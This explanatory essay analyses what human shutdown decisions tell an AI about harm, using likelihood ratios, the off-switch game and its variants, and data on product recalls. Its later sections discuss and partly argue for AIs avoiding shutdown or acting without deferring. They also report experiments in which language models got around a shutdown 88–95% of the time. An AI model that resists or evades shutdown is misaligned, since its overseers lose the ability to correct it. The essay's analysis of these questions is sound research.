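# What Human Shutdown Decisions Tell an AI About Harm

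## What does it mean for a shutdown decision to carry information?

A shutdown decision is any human decision to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system or take it out of use. Companies make such decisions when they pull a faulty chatbot or retire an old model, and governments make them when they ban a product. Some proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, involve a machine that is uncertain about what people value and updates its estimates by observing what they do. For such a machine, a shutdown is evidence that somebody judged stopping it to be better than letting it continue.

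A learner can find out a good deal about harm from shutdown decisions if people stop harmful systems much more often than harmless ones, but very little if they mostly stop systems because of bad press or running costs.

### Why a switch-off counts as evidence

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company saw as a possible risk to mental health. OpenAI began undoing the update on 28 April.

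*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how a robot could learn from being switched off. It treats human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, often an unspoken one, and assumes that people tend to choose the option that serves them better. With an off switch, the person can either do nothing and let the robot finish what it was about to do, or press the switch and make it stay where it is from then on. The robot can therefore treat a press as a comparison between these two outcomes and apply what it learns elsewhere. In the paper's example, a person hits the switch in a panic, and the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was terrible and avoid it in future as well.

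The model allows for mistakes. For the off switch it comes down to

P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much better things would go for the person with the robot stopped, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person presses half the time whatever the robot is doing, and a press is worthless as evidence. As β grows, a press comes close to proof that stopping was better. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, make the same point with lightning: a bolt that cuts the robot's power has nothing to do with what anyone wants, so the robot should learn nothing from it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states the condition directly. The argument holds only as far as human interventions are rational enough to serve as signals.

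In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* credits with "more balanced behavior". A learner could conclude at most that the new version was worse than the old one. The decision doesn't show whether either version was better than no chatbot.

### Kinds of shutdown decision

What a learner can infer therefore depends on what people put in the system's place, and this varies with the kind of decision.

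A pause stops a system, or work on one, and leaves open whether to resume. The people who order it may only want time to investigate. A rollback replaces a released model or feature with its earlier version, as OpenAI did. Retirement, which developers also call deprecation, is a provider's planned end of access to a model. The provider usually announces it well in advance and names a successor, so it is comparing an old model with a newer one and also considering the cost of running both.

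The European Union's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall in its definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to systems that users already have, and aims to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable them. Product safety regulators often use "recall" more loosely, for any action on goods already sold because of a defect, even a software update. The looser sense is more useful here because so many of the recalls on record are that mild. An example of a withdrawal is Apple's removal of Talkie AI, a chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, from its App Store in November 2026 after reports of sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*).

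A ban is a government's order that a system, or a whole class of systems, must stop or must never go on sale. It may have an end date. A ban on a class reflects a judgement about the class, so a learner can infer little from it about any one product in that class.

The choice between these kinds is also informative. As Jeon and colleagues point out, someone who turns a robot off has passed over milder options, such as correcting it, which suggests that those options would not have been enough. The speed of a shutdown may also be a clue. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster, but the sycophantic update lasted three days.

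### Harmfulness

From here on, harmfulness means the net harm a system would do if people left it running, after subtracting its benefits. Harmfulness depends on the future, and once people stop a system, nobody can see what it would have done, so the learner has to infer it. For simplicity, the examples below call a system harmful if it would do more harm than good, and harmless otherwise.

Poor performance is different from harm. The European Commission's text defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a system can perform well and still be harmful. In 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, re-examined the Miko 3, a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the group's researchers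 noted several improvements, including that the robot protested less than before when they ended a conversation. By one standard, a companion toy that a child finds hard to put down is performing very well. Conversely, a program whose answers are so bad that nobody relies on them may harm hardly anyone.

Harmfulness also differs from scandal, because a scandal happens only when people learn about a problem, usually after someone has gone looking for it. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a toy rabbit from Alilo, talked about sex in explicit terms and helped the testers find knives or other hazards around the home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Those two toys made the news, but a worse toy that no one tested would not have.

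### Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio and bits

To see how far one shutdown should move a learner's beliefs, suppose there are 1,000 AI systems and a tenth of them are harmful. People shut down 60% of the harmful systems and 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Shut down | Left running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Before anything happens, the learner should put the chance that a given system is harmful at 10%. When it sees a shutdown, it knows that the system is one of the 240 in the first column, of which 60 are harmful. The chance is now 25%. If people leave the system running, it is one of 760, of which 40 are harmful, and the chance falls to about 5%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

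P(harmful | shutdown) = P(shutdown | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(shutdown) = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.24 = 0.25

The vertical bar reads "given".

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable a shutdown is for a harmful system than for a harmless one, here 60% divided by 20%, or 3. The learner starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the system is harmful and multiplies them by 3 to get 3 to 9, which is the same 25% as before. A ratio of 1, as in the lightning bolt example, would leave the odds unchanged.

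Even with a ratio of 3, three out of four shut-down systems in this population are harmless, because harmless systems are so common that a low rate of mistaken shutdowns still affects many of them.

Information theory offers a second measure, the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A yes-or-no question with a 10% chance of "yes" has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, less than a coin toss because "no" is a fairly safe guess. A shutdown raises the chance to 25% and the uncertainty to 0.81 bits, so the learner has more cause for worry and is also less sure of the answer. A decision to leave the system running lowers the uncertainty to 0.30 bits. Weighted by how often each decision happens, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.42 bits. The decision therefore removes about 0.05 of the original 0.47 bits on average, or roughly a tenth of the uncertainty.

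This average is called mutual information. Medical researchers use it to rate diagnostic tests, where a test result relates to a disease much as a shutdown relates to harm. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* traces the practice to a 1971 paper by Good and Card, who described the patient and doctor as the two ends of a communication channel. In one worked example from *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, a test provides 0.345 bits on average, about seven times as much as the imaginary shutdown decision. The comparison is rough because the two problems start with different amounts of uncertainty.

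Weak evidence can add up. If two separate groups of people each decide to stop the same system, and each decision has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds of harm rise from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a 50% chance. Jeon and colleagues also combine signals this way, assuming the signals are independent once you account for what people want. That condition is hard to meet with real shutdown decisions.

### Confounders and the two errors

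On 23 November 2026 more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. By 3 December Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter. The next day Fairplay welcomed the news that eBay would remove them too. Rachel Franz, who runs Fairplay's programme on young children, said the removals showed that AI toys are unsafe and that parents and advocates "have the power to resist" the companies behind them (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*).

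The more a learner attributes the removals to the campaign, the less evidence they provide that the toys are dangerous. Both retailers received the same letter, so the learner would be wrong to count their decisions as two independent judgments.

Publicity is a confounder in this case, a cause of shutdown other than harm, but it is seldom pure noise. The retailers also had PIRG's test results, and KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* describes Amazon as removing toys that had drawn safety warnings. Some information about harm therefore reached the retailers through the press and the campaign. But a learner that had already read the test results would learn little more from the removals.

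Cost is a cleaner example, because it can be unrelated to harm. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires Claude models because it needs the capacity for new ones. In an email shared in the post *Deprecation notice* on its forum, OpenAI told developers that a round of shutdowns in 2026 would "improve reliability and simplify model selection". Suppose that the owners of the 1,000 imaginary systems also retire 30% of them for reasons like these, regardless of harm. People now stop 72% of the harmful systems and 44% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.6, a shutdown raises the chance of harm only to 15%, and the information from the decision falls from 0.05 bits to 0.02. A system that survives still has about a 5% chance of being harmful, because the retirements removed the same share of both groups. A learner that knew which shutdowns were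 about capacity could exclude them and recover the original ratio, but it would have to trust the stated reasons.

Politics is the remaining large confounder, and its effect is easiest to see where laws differ between states. Giella reports that California's moratorium on AI companion toys covers toys for children under 16, while New York's covers toys for children 12 and younger. A chatbot toy for 14-year-olds would be illegal to sell in California but not in New York, though it would be equally harmful in both states.

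Confounders produce two kinds of error. People stop harmless systems (180 in the table) and leave harmful ones running (40). The toy removals may include an error of the first kind. Amazon's removals included Miko's products, although Miko says PIRG's report named it as the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. That is the manufacturer's own account, and PIRG also had privacy concerns about AI toys in general, so it is unclear whether removing Miko's products was a mistake. AI companions for adults stayed on sale. If any of them do more harm than good, keeping them on sale is an error of the second kind.

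The two errors trade off. Suppose people become more cautious and stop 90% of harmful systems and 60% of harmless ones. Of the thousand systems, they now miss only 10 harmful ones but stop 540 harmless ones, and the likelihood ratio of a shutdown falls to 1.5. A shutdown is now weaker evidence of harm, even though the added caution may well have made the world safer.

In the extreme case, a decision can be right for the people who make it and reveal almost nothing about the system it stops. The November letter asked retailers to sell no AI toys until somebody had proved them safe. Suppose a retailer thinks each toy has a one-in-ten chance of being harmful, and that a harmful toy does more than nine times as much damage as a harmless one does good. The retailer should remove every toy. But because this removes harmful and harmless toys at the same rate, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and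 a learner that already shared the retailer's estimate should still put each toy's chance of being harmful at 10%.

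## How informative must people be for an AI to defer to them?

A shutdown is some evidence of harm whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1, but that is not enough to justify deference. An AI defers when it lets a human decide whether it may go ahead. If the human often stops good actions by mistake, deferring can leave everyone worse off, including the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when deferring pays in the off-switch game, a model with one robot, one person and one action.

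### The off-switch game

The action is worth an amount U to the person, and U may be negative. The person knows U, but the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values. The robot's sole aim is to get the person as much value as it can.

The robot moves first. It can act at once, which means disabling the switch or otherwise getting round the person. It can switch itself off, which counts as zero. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case the person either presses the switch or lets the robot go ahead. The payoffs, which both players share, are these:

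| Robot's move | Person would press | Person would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

Waiting is worthwhile only because the person's choice depends on U, the value of the action. If the person pressed the off switch with a fixed probability regardless of U, waiting would give the robot a mixture of U and 0, and it could do at least as well by either acting or switching itself off, whichever it expected to be better.

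Now suppose the person is rational and presses exactly when U is below zero. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

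Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than either of the other moves, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is because the person allows the action if it is good and presses the switch to stop it if it is bad. The result still holds when the robot is confident, but the robot gains less by waiting. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, it is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

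### What mistakes cost

Real people are not perfectly reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

To cover such cases, write π(U) for the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and suppose that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². By waiting, instead of taking the better of its other two moves, the robot gains

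Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is a correction, in which the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction means the person presses the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so a correction means the person lets it go ahead. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction. |μ|, the size of μ without its sign, is what the robot would expect to lose from a correction unrelated to U. So |μ| · Pr(C) is the expected loss if corrections came at random, as when lightning cuts the power.

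The rest of the formula measures how closely the person's choices follow the action's value. dπ/dU is the slope of π, or how much more likely permission becomes as the action gets slightly better, and E averages that slope over the robot's belief. The formula multiplies this average by the variance σ² because a robot that is less sure of U has more to gain from someone who knows U. If the robot's belief is a normal distribution, σ² · E[dπ/dU] equals the covariance between the action's value and the person's permission, a standard measure of how much two quantities move together.

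If the slope is zero, only the lightning loss is left, and waiting can't benefit the robot. This happens when people press at random, but also when they always press or never press, whatever the robot proposes. If the robot is certain of U, σ² is zero, and waiting is optimal only if the person never makes the wrong choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain the robot should be, using a version of the game where it gets a noisy reading of what the person wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer to the person but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

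### A worked threshold

A bell curve poorly describes a system that is usually helpful but occasionally does serious damage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. It shows that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case.

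Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average, which is better than switching off. If the robot waits, people stop the action with probability h if it is harmful and f if it is harmless. Stopping a harmful action avoids a loss of 30, which adds 0.2 × 30 × h = 6h on average. Stopping a harmless one gives up a gain of 10, which subtracts 0.8 × 10 × f = 8f. Deferring therefore gains 6h − 8f over acting at once, so it is better only if h/f, the likelihood ratio of a shutdown, exceeds 8/6, or 4/3.

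| How people decide | h | f | h/f | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without error | 1 | 0 | no limit | +6 |
| As in the earlier example of 1,000 systems | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | +2 |
| The same, plus retirements unrelated to harm | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.6 | +0.8 |
| With more caution | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| By tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The +2 is the covariance, 2.56, minus the lightning loss, 0.56. For the coin-tossers, the covariance is zero and the lightning loss is 1, which gives −1.

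Deferring is worthwhile when a press is strong enough evidence of harm to make the action's expected value negative. In this example, the robot starts with a 20% chance of harm, and the action's expected value is zero at 25%. A press with a likelihood ratio of 4/3 raises the chance to exactly 25%. A ratio of 3 raises it to about 43%, where the action has an expected value of about −7. A coin-tosser's press leaves the chance at 20%, so a robot that defers to it gives up an action with an expected value of 2.

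The threshold equals the expected benefit of the harmless kind divided by the expected harm of the harmful kind, so it rises as the robot becomes more confident that harm is unlikely. With the same payoffs, it is 3 at a 10% chance of harm, about 6 at 5%, and 33 at 1%. People with a ratio of 3 are therefore worth deferring to at a 20% chance of harm but not at 5%. Above a 25% chance of harm, the robot would switch itself off if left alone, so the test becomes whether people's permission, rather than their veto, is informative enough to change its mind.

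### Neth's two reasons for doubt

Neth uses the hotel example to show how demanding the condition can be. Rob is again 90% sure that Alice would like the booking, but now there is a small probability that her answer is the opposite of what she prefers. If that probability is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. To meet the threshold, Alice would have to be 81 times as likely to refuse a hotel she dislikes as one she likes. The threshold is this high because the bookings she would dislike are rare and only mildly bad, with an average value of −5, compared with 45 for those she would like.

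An answer can mislead in many ways. Rob might mishear, and Alice might be lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. Arguably, if people's answers are unreliable and Rob has good grounds for its confidence, Rob is right not to ask. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues suggesting that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. Neth accepts this argument for an AI with reasonable starting beliefs. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly. If deference depends on the AI's starting beliefs about those values, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. An AI with odd starting beliefs might be quite confident about a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange, and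 go ahead without asking.

Neth's other reason is that an AI might not value learning at all. The case for deference resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can rationally avoid evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines will approximate it. An agent that allows for its own updating errors may sometimes do better by refusing free information.

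Even an AI that does value learning may not defer, because deferring also commits it to following the answer. If Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7. Asking while staying free to ignore her is worth 40, the same as not asking, since Rob would book whatever she said. This seems the more serious of the two worries for shutdown decisions, because it requires only a confident AI and people who make ordinary mistakes.

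### When the AI knows something people don't

In the original game the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and keep the person perfectly rational. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files and an AI writes the code. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one, and the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

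| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the user can judge the code only by the computer's version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the user agrees. This policy is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, because the user can then infer from a request that the code is new-version.

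The likelihood ratio shows why always asking went wrong. The user refuses one of the two harmful combinations and one of the two harmless ones, so the ratio is 1, even though the user has made no mistake. The problem is worse for an AI that knows it has written old-version code, because the user refuses that code exactly when it would have worked.

If the user knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. Short of that, giving the user more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks and the average payoff is 1. If the user sees the full number, the best policy has an average payoff of 4/3, but it requires the AI to run one type of code without asking.

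Communication has a similar effect. An AI that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, letting the AI send a wider but still limited range of messages makes it defer less often under the best policy. The wider range lets the AI and the human coordinate in new ways, some of which involve the AI acting alone.

In all these cases the AI avoids shutdown because doing so raises the user's payoff, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. They leave open how often such examples arise outside the model.

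### Learning from choices

The off-switch game starts the robot with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot forms that belief. A person first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the person's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to serve a new recipe, keep to the old one or ask the person.

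A robot defers to a person who sometimes chooses wrongly only if it models its own uncertainty about the person's preferences. A robot that relies on a single best estimate of those preferences never gains by asking. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, each with 30 noisy choices, the robot with a single best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty did, even when they used fairly crude approximations. In practice, this means avoiding models that give an estimate without a measure of its uncertainty.

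They also consider the case where asking burdens the person. A robot with no uncertainty then never asks, even when the person is perfectly rational, and an uncertain robot asks only if the expected gain is at least as large as the burden. In the worked example, consulting people with h = 0.6 and f = 0.2 would be worthwhile only if the burden were less than 2.

### When the AI has learned enough

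A robot that keeps learning about people will become more confident, and in the worked example greater confidence raises the threshold. This is the basis for an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as the response of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley.

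*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the argument with an AI that thinks one of three sets of values is correct and that people know which. The AI begins to pursue the first set and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first set is wrong and that the other two are equally likely to be right. If no compromise satisfies both, the AI may do best to shut down and leave matters to the humans, who may be less capable but will pursue the right set.

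That holds only if the AI has no better option. It may be able to avoid being shut down, keep observing people until it knows which set is correct, and then pursue that set more effectively than they could. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model, where the robot's only source of information is whether the person presses the switch. They write that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

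Making human behaviour less informative wouldn't keep the AI deferring. As Arbital points out, the AI defers only because what people do is linked to what is really valuable, and the same link lets it learn by watching them. If people's behaviour is informative enough to give the AI a reason to defer, the AI can also learn from it until that reason is gone.

People lose little when an AI stops deferring to them if it has learned the right values and reasons well. The danger is that it becomes confident of something false because it never considered the truth as a possibility. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. If people pressed the off switch, the AI could learn that it had picked the wrong colour, but not that nobody wanted the paperclips.

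### Accepting shutdown whatever it reveals

The rival approach is to build an AI that accepts shutdown regardless of whether a press of the shutdown button is evidence that its actions are harmful. People can then stop it whatever the likelihood ratio is. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the best-known version. The AI has one set of goals for normal work and switches to another, for shutting down safely, when somebody presses the button. This gives it a reason to prevent the press if it expects more utility from normal work, or to cause one if it expects more from shutdown. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that makes the two expected utilities equal, so that the AI has no reason to do either.

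Because of how the correction is calculated, an AI that can rewrite itself has no reason to keep its shutdown code. The correction equals the best the AI could achieve through normal work minus the best it could achieve after the shutdown button is pressed. If the AI destroys its ability to shut down, the second amount falls and the correction rises to compensate, so the AI is no worse off by its own measure.

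A different proposal has the AI reason as if the chance of a press were fixed, say at 25%, so that it sees no point in trying to change it. But the AI would then think it could use the button to influence unrelated events. Suppose an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth. The AI could commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. Because it treats a press as 25% likely, it would calculate that it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. A comment on the article objects more broadly that indifference doesn't address the underlying problem. People wanted an AI to accept correction because it might be wrong, and an indifferent AI doesn't take that possibility into account.

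*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a second paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), pursues the same end by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no gain on a task, however large, can justify disobeying one. They concede that an AI would find it hard to learn this rule from examples of human choices. Elliott Thornley instead proposes an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to how much such an agent can give up. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in a small grid world, where pressing a button lengthens the game. The agents choose the length at random, so they often miss coins they could have collected in a longer game, and Thorstad shows that this loss can be made arbitrarily large.

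Thorstad thinks such measures may be unnecessary, because a request to shut down is a credible sign that continuing could be disastrous. An AI that cares at all about human preferences should then change its mind about what will happen if it continues, especially if people can say how worried they are. The argument therefore still depends on how informative the request is. Thorstad has catastrophes in mind, where the warning would presumably be emphatic, but a routine notice that a model is being replaced gives no such warning.

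The experiments Thorstad reviews loosely fit this picture. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once they knew how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. The tasks were harmless, so the results don't show what a model would do if it had strong reason to think the shutdown was a mistake.

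In the worked example, an AI that accepts every shutdown loses 1 on average with people who decide by coin toss and gains 2 with people whose likelihood ratio is 3. It can still update its beliefs after each press. For such an AI, the likelihood ratio affects what it learns from people and how much it loses from their mistakes, but not whether it obeys.

### From one person to an institution

The person in the off-switch game judges a single action before it happens and knows exactly what it is worth, whereas a company or regulator judges a product that is already in use. The product runs without waiting for approval, so when people leave it running, they may have approved of it or they may never have examined it. Suppose they examine one product in ten and judge those as accurately as before. Then h falls from 0.6 to 0.06 and f from 0.2 to 0.02. The ratio of h to f is still 3, so each shutdown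 is as informative as before, but the gain from deferring drops from 2 to 0.2.

The institution also has to estimate the harm. A developer has test results that a regulator may never see, and users run into problems that the developer doesn't hear about. This situation is much closer to the file-deletion example than to the original game. In the file-deletion example, a decision-maker with half the facts produced a ratio of 1 without making a mistake.

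What a shutdown decision reveals about harm also depends on whose interests it follows. In the game, the person who presses the switch is also the one who gains or loses from the robot's action. A company that withdraws a product weighs its own revenue and legal risk, while much of the harm may fall on other people. Its decisions could track its own interests almost perfectly and still have a slope close to zero when plotted against public harm. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, apart from some cases involving random error, the person in their model never gains by misleading the robot, because the robot is working for that person. That result does not cover a company explaining a withdrawal to customers, investors and courts, because the company may gain by misleading them.

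An institution also has more than one aim. In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues consider a rational person who cares about two things, has to choose between options that trade one against the other, and weighs them a little differently each time. A robot that expects a single consistent scale of value would see this person as making random errors, which would seem largest where the two aims conflict. A committee of engineers, lawyers and sales staff probably behaves the same way when it weighs safety against revenue, even if every member is sensible.

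Finally, the game scores shutdown as zero and assumes that human feedback is free, but institutions pay for investigations, refunds and replacements. A regulator might leave a harmful product alone because removing it would cost more than the harm, which lowers h. Retiring harmless products to save money raises f. The game assumes values for h and f, but an institution's values have to come from its record of which harmful products it stopped and how many harmless ones it also stopped.

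## Do product recalls and drug withdrawals track danger?

Companies have not sold AI long enough to leave a good record of h and f, the shares of harmful and harmless products that people stop. Carmakers, drug companies and medical device makers have been recalling and withdrawing products for decades, so their records are a better place to look. But most of these records cover only removed products. They rarely show how many harmful products stayed on sale, and nobody can calculate h without that number.

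In the United States, manufacturers usually decide whether to recall a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets guidelines for medical device recalls but relies on companies to start them, according to Gies College of Business (2023). George Ball, a recall researcher who spent over a decade managing manufacturing at medical device firms, writes in The Conversation that nearly all medical product recalls are voluntary. How well recalls track danger therefore depends on how companies decide to issue them.

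### How managers decide

Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, ran an experiment with 167 managers at a Fortune 500 medical device firm, who had to decide whether to recall a defective device. They tested whether managers decided differently when a doctor could spot the defect before using the device on a patient, and when the managers understood what had caused it. They repeated the experiment with 614 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

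Managers were less likely to recall a device if a doctor could detect the defect, and more likely if they knew the root cause. To find out why, Ball and colleagues ran a second study, which examined how much harm 372 Mechanical Turk participants expected and how costly they thought the recall would be. Perceived harm and perceived cost both helped explain the effect of detectability, but harm had more influence. Knowing the root cause affected recall decisions through perceived cost. According to Medical Xpress (2018), managers often wait until they understand the cause because this can make the recall cheaper.

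The effect of detectability is partly reasonable, because a defect that doctors catch injures fewer patients. Managers who recall such devices less often may therefore be responding to the danger, but they are making an error if they overestimate how reliably doctors catch the defects. Ball regards the effect as a bias and says the managers were unaware of it.

The effect of knowing the root cause is harder to defend. Patients are no safer when nobody knows why a device fails, and the company may then be unable to tell which units are faulty. Waiting for an explanation lowers h for some of the defects that most need a recall.

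Ball also reports that managers who scored as reflective rather than intuitive on a three-question test recalled much less often, perhaps because they wanted too much data first. Two managers looking at the same device may therefore decide differently, which weakens the link between decision and danger. Because the managers were judging defective devices, the experiment bears only on h and can't show how often companies recall sound ones.

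Executives' financial stakes also seem to matter. A Kelley School of Business article describes a study of 2,144 device recalls at 50 public companies between 2002 and 2015. Companies whose chief executives owned more of the stock recalled devices more slowly, and the delay was more pronounced for severe defects. The University of Illinois reports a delay of 26 days for a 2% increase in the chief executive's percentage of the shares. In a working paper that Ball mentions, new chief executives of consumer goods companies tended to announce several recalls early in their tenure, when people were likely to blame their predecessors. These are correlations, but they suggest that the timing of a recall depends partly on whether executives benefit from waiting.

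### Why car recalls come in clusters

*Hiding in the Herd*, a study by Ujjal Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues of 3,117 car recalls in the United States from 1966 to 2013, found that 73% of them fell in clusters. The average cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and consisted of one leading recall followed by 7.6 others. The researchers used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which one event makes others more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The University of Notre Dame's account of the study gives an example from 2017. Ford announced a recall over leaky fuel tank valves on 21 August, and within days Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled oil hoses.

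Companies have a financial reason to let another company recall first. The share-price penalty for a leading recall was up to 67% larger than for a following one. From the day before the announcement to five days after it, the leader's shares fell by about 0.9% on average relative to expectations, and a follower's by about 0.2%. Both effects had faded within a month.

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the clusters with a game between two firms. A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose a firm must recall a faulty car either now or in the next period. If it goes first, it pays a penalty L, and if it follows a rival, it pays a smaller penalty F. The chance that the rival recalls in the meantime is r, and leaving the car on the market for one more period costs the firm C. Recalling now costs L. Waiting costs C + rF + (1 − r)L on average, so the firm waits if

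C < r(L − F)

With penalties of $50 million and $30 million and an even chance that the rival announces a recall, the firm leaves the car on the market if it expects this to cost less than $10 million. The expected cost includes only costs to the firm, so injuries to drivers count only if the firm expects to pay for them. Once a rival has announced a recall, the firm has no reason to wait, because the penalty for recalling second grows with time.

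Both firms in this game have a product that they will have to recall sooner or later. The rival's announcement affects when they recall it, but doesn't change the defects, so the clustering of recalls is more reason to distrust a recall's date than the recall itself. Clustering doesn't prove that every recalled car was faulty, but a company that loses money by announcing a recall has little reason to invent a defect.

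The clusters could have other explanations. Rivals might share a defect, for example because they buy parts from the same supplier. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) found that 47% of 2,120 US car recalls from 2009 to 2018 involved a supplier. But a bad part would normally lead to recalls of the same kind of component, and only 81 of the 266 clusters had a follower that recalled the same kind of component as the leader. A leading recall could also prompt rivals to check their own cars and find real faults, in which case the timing would reflect what they had just learned.

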